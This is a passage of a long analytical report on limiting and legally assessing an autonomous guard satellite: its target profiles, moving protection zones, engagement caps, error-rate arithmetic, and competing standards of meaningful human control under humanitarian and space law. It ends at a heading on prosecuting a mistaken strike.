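A target profile never exactly matches what a commander wants to attack. Richard Moyes illustrates this with landmines in *Target profiles* (2019), a paper for the British organisation Article 36. A common anti-vehicle mine explodes under a load of about 150 kilograms, but researchers at Loughborough University found that a skipping child can press down harder than that. The commander therefore has to know what else fits the profile where the weapon will operate, because a child is far more likely to set off the mine near a village than in an empty desert.

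Arrangement B's profile has the same problem with repair craft, including any that the state itself sends to refuel the communications satellite.

The operator can narrow the profile. Suppose the guard may jam a craft only if it is still closing at more than 10 metres per second when it is 10 kilometres away. Careful repair operators brake well before that point, so most of their craft would no longer match. A craft closing at 50 metres per second would still match, and the guard would have 100 seconds to act before it came within 5 kilometres. But an attacker that approached at 5 metres per second would no longer match. Moyes explains that narrow profiles miss more real targets, while crude ones need stricter control over where the weapon operates.

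In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC proposes a stricter limit, under which autonomous weapons may be used only against objects that are military by nature, such as warships and missiles. It warns of cases like a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to civilian use before the strike. A commercial satellite on a short military lease poses the same problem in orbit. Earlier versions of the UN draft included this limit on targets, but negotiators had removed it by August 2026.

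A state could still adopt the restriction for its own guard satellite. The operator would load a list of enemy military satellites that trackers have followed since launch, and the guard would engage only an object that was both on the list and matched the approach profile. Suppose the device wrongly classes 1 per cent of harmless craft as hostile and wrongly matches 5 per cent of them to the list. If the two errors are independent, both would occur for only 0.05 per cent of harmless craft. The real rate could be higher, because sunlight in the guard's camera could cause both errors at once. The list would also leave out a commercial craft that the enemy had hired to attack, so a person would have to deal with that case.

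Some people want weapons to recognise what they must spare as well as what they may attack, for instance by holding fire when they detect an ambulance. Moyes objects that this makes civilians responsible for being recognisable, whereas the law presumes that an object is civilian in case of doubt. A guard that spared only craft transmitting a registered repair signal would have this fault because a repair craft with a broken transmitter would lose its protection.

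Moyes is less worried about a ship's missile defence system that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire. The guard could similarly refrain from transmitting when a known neighbour is inside the jammer's beam. It would need only the neighbour's position, which the state can obtain, and not its purpose. But Moyes suggests that users should not rely on such features when they estimate civilian harm. Relying on them would give users a reason to use the weapon in riskier places.

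The profile also has to stay as the operator approved it. Moyes suggests a ban on profiles that can change during use. The rolling text similarly called on states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention.

### An area that moves

On land, a commander can draw the permitted area on a map, but a region fixed in space would be useless for the guard satellite. Satellites in the geostationary ring move at about 3 kilometres per second, so the communications satellite would travel from the centre of a zone with a 50-kilometre radius to its edge in about 16 seconds.

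A zone fixed above a point on the Earth works better in the geostationary ring, but only roughly. Operators there commonly let a satellite drift 0.05 to 0.1 degrees, or about 37 to 74 kilometres, on either side of its assigned position, so it could leave a 50-kilometre zone meant to protect it. In low orbit such a zone would not work, because a satellite would travel from its centre to its edge in about seven seconds.

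For these reasons arrangements A and B measure the distance from the protected satellite, so the permitted area moves with it. If the state moved the satellite to a new position at one degree a day, the permitted area would sweep through about 736 kilometres of the ring every day, past satellites that the operator never considered when authorising the mission. The authorisation should name the stretch of the ring as well as the distance, and lapse if the protected satellite leaves that stretch.

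Cutting the distance from 50 to 25 kilometres would reduce the number of harmless craft that enter the zone to about a quarter if they come from all directions. The reduction would be smaller if most of them travel along the ring. But under approval, with detection at the edge of the zone, the operator's time to decide about a craft closing at 10 metres per second would fall from 75 minutes to 33, which is probably still enough. At 100 metres per second it would fall from about seven minutes to three, which is probably too little.

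Distance alone is also a poor sign of danger. A dead satellite drifting 10 kilometres below the ring would spend about a day inside a 50-kilometre zone without threatening anything. The area limit works only in combination with a profile that includes where the object is heading.

### Time and the number of engagements

A time limit raises the question of when one attack ends and another begins. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in a SIPRI report on autonomous weapons and humanitarian law, point out that Additional Protocol I does not settle this. An attack might begin when the operator activates the weapon, or only when an object comes into direct danger. It might end when the weapon switches off, runs out of ammunition or stops searching.

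The answer matters because a new attack presumably requires a new legal assessment, while resuming a suspended attack may not. Giving the weapon new instructions, such as a different target profile, could also start a new attack. For arrangement B, the cautious course is to treat every renewal after 72 hours as a new attack, so that someone has to reconsider the target, the objects near it and the state of the war before extending the period.

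Moyes argues that a weapon should need a separate human decision for each attack. A cap on the number of engagements enforces this. With a cap of one, the guard jams one craft and then waits for the operator.

A cap on engagements is most useful against faults that repeat. If a failing sensor makes every craft look hostile, a guard with no cap will engage each one that comes near, while a cap of one limits it to a single mistake. However, an enemy can use up that engagement with a cheap decoy and then attack. The state could reduce this risk by letting the operator reset the cap whenever the link is working.

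### The weapon and the ways to stop it

Ruling out the interceptor makes the guard's mistakes easier to reverse, though it does not make the guard better at recognising attackers. The operator can also limit each transmission to, say, ten minutes, after which the guard must check that the craft still matches the profile. A repair craft that had lost its link and backed away would no longer match, so its owner would regain contact.

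The rolling text listed self-destruction among the ways to end a weapon's operation. This is sensible for a mine, but in the geostationary ring it would create fragments, which is why the operator ruled out the interceptor. The guard should lock its weapons instead.

An authorisation that expires by itself is safer than one that a person has to cancel, because it still ends if the link fails. A clock on the guard would count down the 72 hours and lock the jammer unless a valid renewal arrived. If a radiation fault crashes the computer, the guard should restart with its weapons locked. Otherwise, a crash in hour 60 could restart the 72-hour count without anybody noticing.

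Arrangement A, which allows the interceptor, also needs a way to abort it in flight. The interceptor should keep enough fuel to leave the ring after an abort, because even an intact interceptor is a hazard if it drifts among other satellites.

### Controlling the surroundings

Armed forces can declare an exclusion zone at sea or in the air and warn civilian traffic to stay out. On land they can put up fences. Boulanin and colleagues note that armed forces already use such measures with sea mines and air defence systems.

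Nobody can physically close off part of an orbit, and satellites already inside the guard's zone may have no other assigned position to move to. A declared exclusion zone would also face legal objections, because the Outer Space Treaty leaves space free for all states to use and forbids them from appropriating any part of it.

The state could more realistically ask satellite operators to report any planned approach within 50 kilometres, and give them a telephone number staffed at all hours. Relatively few companies and agencies operate near any one position in the ring, so the state could also contact them directly. When somebody reports a visit, the operator can exempt the visiting craft or suspend the guard until the craft has left.

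Boulanin and colleagues warn that controlling the environment does not relieve the user of the duty to judge each attack. A craft that arrives unannounced is not necessarily hostile, because its owner may never have seen the request to give notice. An enemy could also report an attack as a repair mission.

Supervision is the remaining control, and limits on the weapon affect how many people that takes. Boulanin and colleagues cite a rule of thumb for robotic vehicles from the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, which calls for one person for each vehicle and each payload, plus a safety officer. If the jammer and the interceptor count as the guard's two payloads, the guard needs four people on duty, or 36 eight-hour shifts over 72 hours. Without the interceptor, it needs three people and 27 shifts.

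### How many mistakes to expect

A simple formula shows how these limits combine:

expected wrong engagements = N × f × (1 − c)

N is the number of harmless approaches during the mission, f is the rate at which the device wrongly classes them as hostile, and c is the share of those errors that the operator catches. Limits on area and time reduce N, as does advance notice from repair companies. A narrower profile reduces f, and good supervision raises c.

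Suppose that 200 harmless craft approach the communications satellite each year and that f is 1 per cent. Both figures are invented. In arrangement C the guard works alone all year, so it makes 200 × 0.01 = 2 wrong engagements.

In arrangement B the guard is active for only 72 hours, during which it should meet about 1.64 harmless craft. If nobody catches its errors, it should make about 0.016 wrong engagements per mission, or one every 61 missions.

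Arrangement A has the same N, but a person checks each engagement. An operator who catches 90 per cent of the errors reduces the result to 0.0016, or about one in 610 missions. An operator who catches only 20 per cent reduces it to 0.013, which is hardly better than B. Approval therefore helps little unless the operator can tell when the device is wrong.

These results are very sensitive to f, and published accuracy figures are not much help in choosing it. Moyes quotes a 2003 Russian paper stating that modern anti-vehicle mines could classify their target with a probability above 0.95, but this figure does not measure how often harmless objects set the mines off. If the guard satellite had a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, C would produce ten wrong engagements a year.

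Also, f and c are not independent, because automation bias may grow as the device improves. Suppose engineers cut f from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and the operator in A then catches 20 per cent of the errors instead of 90. The expected number of wrong engagements falls only from 0.0016 to 0.0013, or by about a fifth, although the device makes a tenth as many errors.

### How much testing each arrangement needs

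The state can also start from the number of mistakes it is willing to accept and work out how accurate the device must be. If it accepts T mistakes per mission, the device's error rate must be below T ÷ (N × (1 − c)). The 3/n rule then gives the number of harmless approaches that the device must classify in testing without an error.

The table uses a tolerance of 0.001 wrong engagements per mission, which is also an invented figure. The row on scenarios uses 150 runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.1, as in the earlier example. The last row shows how long one guard would take to meet that many harmless craft in real traffic.

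| | A, operator catches 90% | A, operator catches 20% | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable f | 0.6% | 0.076% | 0.061% | 0.0005% |
| Independent tests without a failure | about 490 | about 3,900 | about 4,900 | about 600,000 |
| Simulated scenarios, 150 runs each | about 50 | about 420 | about 520 | about 64,000 |
| Years of real traffic | 2.5 | 20 | 25 | 3,000 |

A state could feasibly gather the evidence for arrangement A with an attentive operator. A test team could reasonably produce fifty good scenarios. The state could also run the targeting software on several satellites with the weapons locked and record what it would have done. Ten satellites, each meeting 200 harmless craft a year, would supply 490 real approaches in about three months and 4,900 in two and a half years. No comparable method could supply the evidence for C.

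The saving in A depends on proof that the operator catches 90 per cent of errors. Catching 29 planted false alarms out of 29 would show a rate of at least 90 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and this takes far less work than several thousand more device tests. But the planted alarms have to resemble the device's real mistakes. A false alarm that gets past good sensors will probably convince a person too, especially one who sees the same data. If the planted alarms are easier to spot, the measured catch rate will be too high.

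The table also favors B, because B's mission lasts three days and C's lasts a year. A tolerance of 0.001 per mission would allow B about 0.12 wrong engagements over a year of continuous renewals, roughly 120 times as many as C. If the state applied the same yearly tolerance to both, B would also need 600,000 tests.

Renewing B all year without fresh judgement produces the same number of mistakes as C, because a year contains about 122 periods of 72 hours and 122 × 0.016 is about 2. Dividing the year into short periods reduces mistakes only if the operator uses the breaks between them to change something.

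For instance, the state could activate B only when intelligence pointed to an attack. Ten activations a year would reduce the expected number of wrong engagements to 0.16. Or the operator could call the neighbouring companies before each renewal and exempt the visits they reported. If this exempted nine in ten harmless approaches, a full year of renewals would lead to about 0.2 wrong engagements, the same as a full year of approval by an operator who catches 90 per cent of errors.

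A cap on engagements does little to lower the yearly figure for C. With a cap of one and no reset, the chance of a wrong engagement during the year would still be about 87 per cent, because a first mistake is very likely among 200 harmless visitors. The cap would prevent the second and third mistakes.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only harm to the innocent and ignores the attacks that the guard satellite fails to stop, so a guard that is never switched on scores best. A single 72-hour activation in a year leaves the communications satellite unguarded for more than 99 per cent of that year. Narrower profiles, smaller zones and lower caps all let more attackers through. To weigh missed attacks against harm to the innocent, the state would also need to estimate how many attacks to expect, how many the guard would stop, and how much harm losing the satellite would cause.

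The formula also does not cover deliberate deception, because f is an average over ordinary traffic. An enemy could hire a neutral repair company for a real job on a nearby satellite and specify a route that matches the guard's target profile. The chance of a wrong engagement would then be close to 100 per cent, regardless of the test results. Limiting the guard to jamming, capping its engagements and calling the repair company would all help.

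The formula also counts every wrong engagement equally. If the guard in C used the interceptor in one engagement out of ten, its two mistakes a year would include one wrong strike every five years on average. That strike could do more damage than decades of mistaken jamming. The state could give strikes more weight, but how much more would be a judgement about harm that tests cannot settle. The weighting would also have to allow for jamming that causes a collision.

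No rule of law, including humanitarian law, sets an acceptable rate of mistaken attacks, and the tolerance of 0.001 is only a convenient number. Negotiators have been moving away from even a general standard of reliability. The UN draft that the ICRC endorsed in August 2026 would have required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. Human Rights Watch reported in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final version, adopted in early September, no longer mentioned predictability or reliability. Russia and the United States had insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final text is also non-binding, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

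*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that in November the parties to the convention gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Until that work produces something firmer, each state has to choose its own tolerance, and whether the resulting arrangement is lawful is a separate question. It would be sensible to put the tolerance in writing before testing begins, because a team that has already run 500 tests without a failure will be tempted to choose a tolerance that 500 tests can meet.

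## Judging whether the remaining human control is legally adequate

A guard satellite could make no more mistakes than its owner has chosen to tolerate and still leave people with very little control over its attacks. Lawyers disagree about whether that would be unlawful in itself. Some hold that the law requires only that a weapon reliably attack lawfully. Others would require a person to control every attack, and several proposals lie in between. An adviser has to know which of these standards already bind the state and whether the satellite would meet each one.

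### Existing law and the UN negotiations

As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. However, states lack a dedicated protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons with specific prohibitions and restrictions.

The convention's parties affirmed eleven guiding principles in 2019. Under these principles, people stay responsible for decisions to use weapons because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, and how people and machines should interact depends on the setting and the weapon's capabilities. The principles set no minimum level of control and are political commitments, not treaty rules. The expert group's 2025 rolling text called for human judgement and control suited to the context. The version adopted in September 2026 omits predictability and reliability, and it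 is not binding either.

The convention's review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, left the legal position unchanged. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), the 128 parties agreed to work towards an accord by 2028. Nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty quickly, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The convention works by consensus, so any party can block a proposal. A News reports that the expert group may recommend a legal form for the new instrument, including a binding protocol. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to agree a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

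UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons are recommendations, so the votes for them are less decisive than they look. In December 2023, 152 states voted for the first, and 166 voted for the second a year later. In October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved another, which the ICRC, in a statement quoted by A News, describes as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. An "instrument" can be non-binding, which helps explain why 163 states supported the resolution when only about 100 pressed for a treaty in Geneva.

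Neither the 2019 principles nor the first two resolutions mention outer space, and reporting on the 2026 text and the review conference gives no sign that either deals with it. That does not exempt orbit, because the convention covers armed conflicts without limiting them to land, sea or air. A new protocol would presumably apply to satellites unless its drafters excluded them. The word "lethal" in the expert group's mandate could cause more trouble, because a state might argue that a satellite that only jams other uncrewed satellites is not lethal. A separate UN working group deals with the arms race in outer space, so autonomous satellites could easily become a side issue in both forums.

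### Compliance as the only test

*Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) argues that debating the amount of human control distracts from the more important question of whether an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets lawfully. It concludes that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the rule on precautions, prescribes an analysis without requiring a human to carry it out. Future weapons might do that analysis as well as people do, or better.

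Jensen also relies on what states have said. The parties to the conventional weapons convention have never acknowledged that the law requires human involvement in selecting and engaging targets, and their views vary widely. In 2019 the United Kingdom argued that nobody had produced clear evidence that existing rules were inadequate. It preferred to judge control by the combined effect of safeguards from a weapon's design through its use. Masahiro Kurosaki, a lawyer whom Jensen quotes, thinks the law focuses on human decisions because of its history, and that lawyers should explore alternatives.

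The best reason to accept this view is that the rules on attacks exist to protect civilians. If the guard satellite could tell repair craft from attackers more accurately than a tired operator, requiring the operator's approval might increase wrong engagements. The crew of the USS Vincennes made this kind of error when they misread accurate data from their system and mistook an airliner for an attacking fighter.

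The wording of Article 57 supports the opposite view. It binds "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and "those" is hard to read as including a targeting computer. The ICRC holds that people must determine whether their attacks are lawful and cannot delegate that judgment to a machine. A defender of Jensen's position could answer that a commander who relies on a well-tested device still makes the decision, using the device much as commanders use an intelligence report.

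That comparison works fairly well for identifying a target but badly for proportionality. An intelligence report reaches the commander before the decision, whereas in arrangement C nobody sees the guard's assessment until after it has acted. Proportionality is also harder to test. Engineers can check whether the guard recognised a repair craft, because somebody knows what the craft was, but they have no independent record of how much disruption to a neighbour's customers is excessive to protect one communications satellite. Testers could compare the guard's answers with those of experienced commanders, but then human judgement would again be the standard.

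Jensen's test is also stricter than it sounds, because a state that relies on the device's performance needs evidence of it. Arrangement C would need far more evidence than anyone could gather, so someone could agree with Jensen about the law and still conclude that C is unlawful in the geostationary ring.

### American policy on human judgement

The current version of the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09*, in effect since 25 January 2023, requires designers to make weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive is internal policy that binds the American armed forces but creates no duty for other states.

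The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper saying that the right level can differ between weapons, domains of warfare and functions of the same weapon. Just Security notes that the phrase has no agreed definition. The flexibility lets one policy cover both a ship's defensive gun, which has seconds to fire, and a planned strike on a satellite, which may take weeks to prepare. It also makes it hard for a reviewer to fail any weapon, because the standard adjusts to each one.

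Defenders of the policy can point to its procedures, which require adequate training for operators and an interface they can readily understand. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons, although the deputy secretary of defence can waive that step in cases of urgent military need. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defence secretary must now notify Congress of any waiver and report every year on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

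The directive's 2023 wording does not appear to have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a deadline of 3 September for updating it, which passed without a new version being made public. The law requires the defence secretary to tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days, but the committees need not publish what they are told. An adviser should use the 2023 wording and check for a newer version before relying on it.

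The memorandum requires AI in national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. If the Pentagon carries that definition into the next version of the directive, a satellite that nobody can contact will be harder to justify than it is now. But the White House also wants faster adoption of AI and fewer barriers to it, so that version could loosen other requirements.

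Congress may define the standard itself. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill in June that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. Weapons would have to allow for supervision, let operators intervene in or end an engagement, include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and record the data and logic behind how they select targets. In late November, Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that negotiators were still working on the final bill, so these requirements remain a proposal.

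A Pentagon official told Bloomberg, in a story carried by NDTV, that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, but the directive does not require this. The revised targeting doctrine described in the same story acknowledges that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

### Control over each attack

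The British organisation Article 36, which shares its name with the treaty rule on weapons reviews, began promoting the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Heather Roff, an American scholar of military ethics, and Richard Moyes developed it in a 2016 briefing paper for the organisation. They start from two cases that most people would find unacceptable. In one, a machine applies force with no human control. In the other, a person presses a button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation.

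Roff and Moyes conclude that meaningful human control requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology. The user needs accurate information about the intended result, how the weapon works and where it will operate. There must be time for human judgement and a chance to intervene, and somebody must be accountable for the outcome.

They apply these requirements to individual attacks because commanders make a legal judgement for each attack. If a state could treat a year of autonomous activity as one attack, a single judgement at the start would cover the whole year, and the duties to verify targets and weigh civilian harm would lose most of their practical effect.

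Critics fairly object that "meaningful" is no clearer than "appropriate", although the 2016 paper at least lists what a reviewer should look for. An artillery shell can meet the standard even though nobody controls it after it leaves the gun, which answers the objection that the standard would condemn ordinary weapons. The gunner knows where the shell should land and can find out who is there, and the shell does not search for something else to hit. Control in this sense includes what the user can know and limit beforehand, as well as any ability to steer.

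This brings the standard closer to American policy than the rival slogans suggest. Under that policy, judgement covers how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control. The important difference is that Roff and Moyes require a judgement for each attack, while the American directive does not specify how many attacks one judgement may cover.

### Control that varies with the weapon and its setting

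The Italian lawyer Daniele Amoroso and philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini have tried to make the standard both flexible and specific. They begin with the purposes of human control, which are to catch a machine's errors before they cause harm, to have someone who can bear responsibility for the attack, and to ensure that a moral agent, rather than a machine, decides whether to kill somebody.

They then use a scale of five levels devised by Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist:

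| Level | What the person does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates about a specific target before starting an attack |
| 2 | Chooses from targets that a program suggests |
| 3 | Approves or rejects a target that a program has selected |
| 4 | Has a limited time to veto an attack that a program will otherwise make |
| 5 | Has no part in selecting or attacking the target |

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose levels 1 and 2 as the default, with exceptions that states could agree on for particular weapons and uses. Level 4 might be acceptable for defensive weapons used only against objects, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Level 5 would be unacceptable unless the area and period of use were so tightly limited that people could foresee which targets the weapon would attack.

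The scale gives a reviewer more guidance than either "appropriate" or "meaningful", but its exceptions depend on an international agreement that does not exist. Until states reach one, the strict default would apply even to defensive guns that navies have used for decades. A commander could reasonably object to a warship losing that protection during the negotiations. The scale is easier to use as a guide for one state's own policy, because the state can write its own list of exceptions.

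### The Red Cross position

In a position published in October 2025 and reissued with an executive summary in 2026, the ICRC asks states for a binding treaty that combines restrictions with bans on two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and those designed or used to target people directly.

For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants limits on the types of target and on the duration, scale and area of operation. It would allow their use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and only under effective supervision by people who can step in and switch the weapons off in time.

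Some of the limits proposed by the ICRC restate existing law. Humanitarian law already prohibits weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects they cannot limit. The ICRC thinks that a device whose machine learning changes its behaviour after activation may fall under that prohibition. The proposed ban on targeting people and the requirement that civilian objects be absent go further, although the ICRC regards many of its limits as clarifying existing duties.

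Current practice is a good argument for these limits. The ICRC observes that armed forces use most autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent or where barriers keep them out. Many of these weapons are fixed in place, and almost all have a human supervisor. A treaty with these limits would therefore leave most existing weapons in service. The ICRC also cites the ban on blinding lasers, which states adopted before the weapons were in wide use.

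Opponents can reply that predictability is a matter of degree, since nobody can fully explain the output of a large neural network or how a tired operator reaches a decision. The word "sufficiently" allows for this but gives up some of the clarity that the ICRC wants from a treaty. Robert Work's warning that strict rules can push commanders towards cruder weapons also applies here. In orbit, commanders might use an interceptor under full human control instead of a jammer that acts by itself. The interceptor might satisfy the rules on autonomy and still do much more damage.

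### An operator always in the loop

In 2025, the International Institute of Space Law's working group proposed the simplest rule, that an operator should always be in the loop when AI-driven satellites select targets. The proposal is not binding because it comes from a body of experts, but it is the only one of these standards written for space.

A fixed rule is easy to teach and fairly easy to check, and it avoids the argument about what "meaningful" means. But the same report acknowledges that communication delays may prevent an operator from taking part, and if a delay excuses a state from the rule, the rule no longer always applies.

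The excuse that communication limits prevented human approval is weaker in some orbits than in others. In the geostationary ring, the signal delay is far too short to rule out approval. In low orbit, the obstacle is long gaps in contact, which a state can largely close with relay satellites or more ground stations. A sensible exception would cover only cases in which no available communications system could have reached the satellite in time. Otherwise, a state could escape the rule by declining to pay for relays.

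The rule would also leave the communications satellite undefended if an enemy jammed the control link. This is the best argument against applying the rule without exceptions, and it holds in every orbit.

### "Control" in the Outer Space Treaty

Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, a state that has registered a space object "shall retain jurisdiction and control" over it while it is in outer space. "Control" here means the state's authority over its object, not a person's control over an attack. It establishes which state may make rules for the satellite and give it commands, and that other states may not seize or direct it.

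"Control" in Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty cannot simply mean the practical ability to steer. Thousands of dead satellites no longer respond to commands, yet nobody thinks that their owners are breaching the article or that anyone may take the satellites.

Bratu and Freeland question how well the traditional concept of control fits spacecraft that act with growing independence. A dead satellite drifts, while an autonomous one selects actions that its registering state may not have foreseen and may be unable to stop. The state keeps its legal authority in both cases, but that authority does little to protect other states if it has no effect on what the satellite does.

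One could read "control" as a duty to keep some practical means of directing a working spacecraft. This reading would help other states, but it would stretch the text a long way and would not show whether a person had judged a particular attack. A guard satellite that accepted every command to change its orbit would satisfy the duty even if its targeting software ran without supervision. New rules on autonomous satellites would be clearer if they named the function that people must control, such as movement, target selection or the release of a weapon.

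Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty is also easy to misread. It requires states to provide "continuing supervision" of private activities in space, which means that a government must oversee its companies, not that a person must be on the loop. A licensing authority can provide this oversight without watching any satellite in real time.

### The guard satellite under each standard

The table assumes that the guard operates in the geostationary ring.

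| Standard | Legal status | Arrangement A | Arrangement B | Arrangement C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance only (Jensen) | The duties bind states; whether they are the only test is disputed | Can pass | Contested | Fails |
| "Appropriate" human judgement | American policy | Passes | Probably passes | Contested |
| Meaningful control over each attack (Roff and Moyes) | Proposal | Passes if the operator can really judge | Contested | Fails |
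| Control that varies (Amoroso and Tamburrini) | Proposal | Contested | Contested | Fails |
| Prohibitions and restrictions (ICRC) | Partly existing law, partly proposal | Passes, as a person selects the target | Contested | Fails |
| Operator always in the loop (IISL) | Proposal | Passes | Contested | Fails |
| Article VIII control | Binding, but not about attacks | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |

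Arrangement A rates well in the table, but that rating is too high if approval has become a formality. Roff and Moyes would not count an operator who accepts every alarm within seconds as exercising meaningful control. An operator who approved the interceptor without considering the fragments would also fail the compliance test.

A is contested under Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale because the guard detects a craft, proposes it as a target and waits for approval, which is level 3, below their default. The operator could probably raise it to level 2 or even level 1 by starting from independent information, such as ground tracking and a call to the craft's owner, and choosing the target afresh. There is usually time for this in the ring. Two operators with identical equipment could therefore be at different levels if one investigates and the other only answers the prompt.

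Under the compliance test, the result for B depends on the traffic. The approach profile may be good enough if no civilian craft has reason to come near, but not if repair craft are working nearby. A state might also argue that jamming is not an attack, so most of the duties don't apply, but that argument is risky if a craft could collide after losing its link.

B probably satisfies American policy because a person has set limits on how, when, where and why the guard will act. It will jam, within 72 hours and 50 kilometres, to protect one satellite. The case is harder if the reason for the authorisation disappears while the guard is still active. Just Security gives the example of drones sent to attack a particular formation of tanks that scatters before they arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the individual tanks. A ceasefire or an unexpected repair mission would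 raise similar doubts about B. The Senate's bill would not necessarily remove these doubts, because a weapon designed to allow supervision might still operate unsupervised when the link fails.

Whether B gives meaningful control over each attack depends largely on what counts as one attack. If the whole 72-hour activation is one attack, a person authorised it with some knowledge of the setting, but if each act of jamming is a separate attack, nobody judged any of them. The second reading is better for orbit because the craft that arrive on the first and third days may have nothing in common except their paths. By comparison, a commander who releases a weapon over one group of vehicles has at least judged that group.

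On Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale, B is at level 4 if an operator is watching and can stop the jamming, and at level 5 if nobody is watching. A supervised B resembles the defensive weapons used against objects, for which they make an exception. However, the usual examples of those weapons have only seconds to stop a missile, whereas most craft near the guard would take over an hour to arrive. If B were unsupervised, people would need to be able to foresee its targeting decisions, and the example of an unannounced repair mission shows that they often could not.

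For the ICRC, B counts as an autonomous weapon only if jamming applies force. That is hard for the ICRC to deny, because it counts an operation expected to disable a satellite as an attack even without physical damage. If B is covered, it has two serious problems under the proposed treaty. Its profile could match objects that are not military by nature, and civilian satellites are present in the ring. A list of known enemy military satellites would solve the first problem. The second depends on whether "present" means inside the guard's 50-kilometre zone, within reach of its jamming beam or anywhere in the ring. The beam's reach is the most sensible measure, because it determines which satellites could lose their signals.

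The space-law institute's rule would exclude B if its targeting system counts as AI-driven. A few lines of code that check speed, direction and distance would not be AI in the everyday sense. It would be odd, though, if a state could avoid human approval by choosing a cruder device. The rule would work better if it covered every satellite that selects targets, whatever software it uses.

C is contested only under American policy. The policy's wording does not rule it out, and senior officials could approve it or waive their review. But the device chooses the weapon and the target, the operator sets the time only to within a year, and no distance is set. Although the policy calls for people to make such decisions, in C they decide little except why the state wants a guard. Officials would need an unusually good explanation for calling that an appropriate level of judgement. In a remote orbit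 used only by the two enemies, C might pass the compliance test, but it would still not meet the proposals that require control over each attack or an operator in the loop.

The state could also combine A and B by requiring approval while the link works and letting the guard jam on its own only when the link fails. This fares better than B because a person judges most craft individually. Under the institute's rule, the state would have to rely on the exception for communication problems. That exception refers to delay, so the drafters would need to extend it to a link that an enemy has cut.

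### Whether the rarity of people in orbit lowers the threshold

A lower threshold for human control might seem justified for the guard satellite because it would attack machines, and autonomous weapons cause most alarm when they target people. Only about ten people are usually in orbit, all far below the geostationary ring.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's three purposes of control help test this argument. The absence of people weakens the concern about moral agency, since a mistake in the ring would not normally mean that a machine had decided to kill its human target. The other two purposes are largely unaffected, because the guard can still misidentify a repair craft, and the craft's owner will still want to know who is responsible.

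Civilian objects are legally protected from attack even when nobody is inside them, so a commercial satellite has the same protection as an empty office building. Losing a satellite may also affect people on the ground who depend on it, for example by disrupting air traffic or cutting off an aid organisation. The ring contains more than 500 working satellites, many of them civilian.

If the guard jammed a satellite in a nuclear power's early-warning system, that state might think somebody was trying to blind it before a missile attack. The mistake could put millions of people on Earth at risk, even though nobody in orbit would be hurt. This is a reason for stricter human control near such satellites.

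The better argument for a lower threshold concerns satellites and their users, not astronauts. In an orbit where only the two enemies operate, the guard could hit few uninvolved objects, and few civilians would lose anything if it made a mistake. A state could reasonably let the guard operate there for longer or over a larger zone, if it had checked the traffic and would learn about new arrivals.

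Distance can also support a higher threshold. The usual reason for letting a ship's defensive gun fire by itself is that its crew has too little time to decide. Slow approaches in the geostationary ring often give an operator an hour or more, so that reason does not apply to most of the craft that the guard satellite would meet.

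## Deciding who answers when the wrong satellite is hit

A guard satellite can pass its weapons review, satisfy most standards of human control and still destroy the wrong craft. Suppose a company from a neutral state sends a repair craft to refuel a television satellite close to the protected communications satellite. The craft corrects its course, which puts it on a collision course with the communications satellite for a few minutes. The guard classifies the manoeuvre as an attack and fires its interceptor, which bursts the craft's fuel tank. A fragment later cripples a third country's weather satellite.

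The repair company will want its money back, its government will want an explanation, and some people will want to see somebody punished. Who answers depends heavily on why the guard fired. Five causes are worth comparing:

- **Careless choice of target.** The guard is in arrangement A, and the operator approves the strike within seconds without telephoning the craft's owner.
- **Concealed sensor fault.** Engineers at the manufacturer know that glare makes the guard's camera misjudge distances, and they leave this out of the test file.
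- **Wrong profile.** A planning officer loads an approach profile that lacks the condition about braking.
- **Ignored warning.** The repair company reports the visit a day ahead, and the duty officer reads the message but leaves the guard armed.
- **Unforeseeable behaviour.** The targeting software reacts to a combination of sunlight and movement that no reasonable tester would have thought of.

In the last four cases, the state has altered arrangement B so that a match with the profile releases the interceptor.

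### What a prosecutor would have to prove

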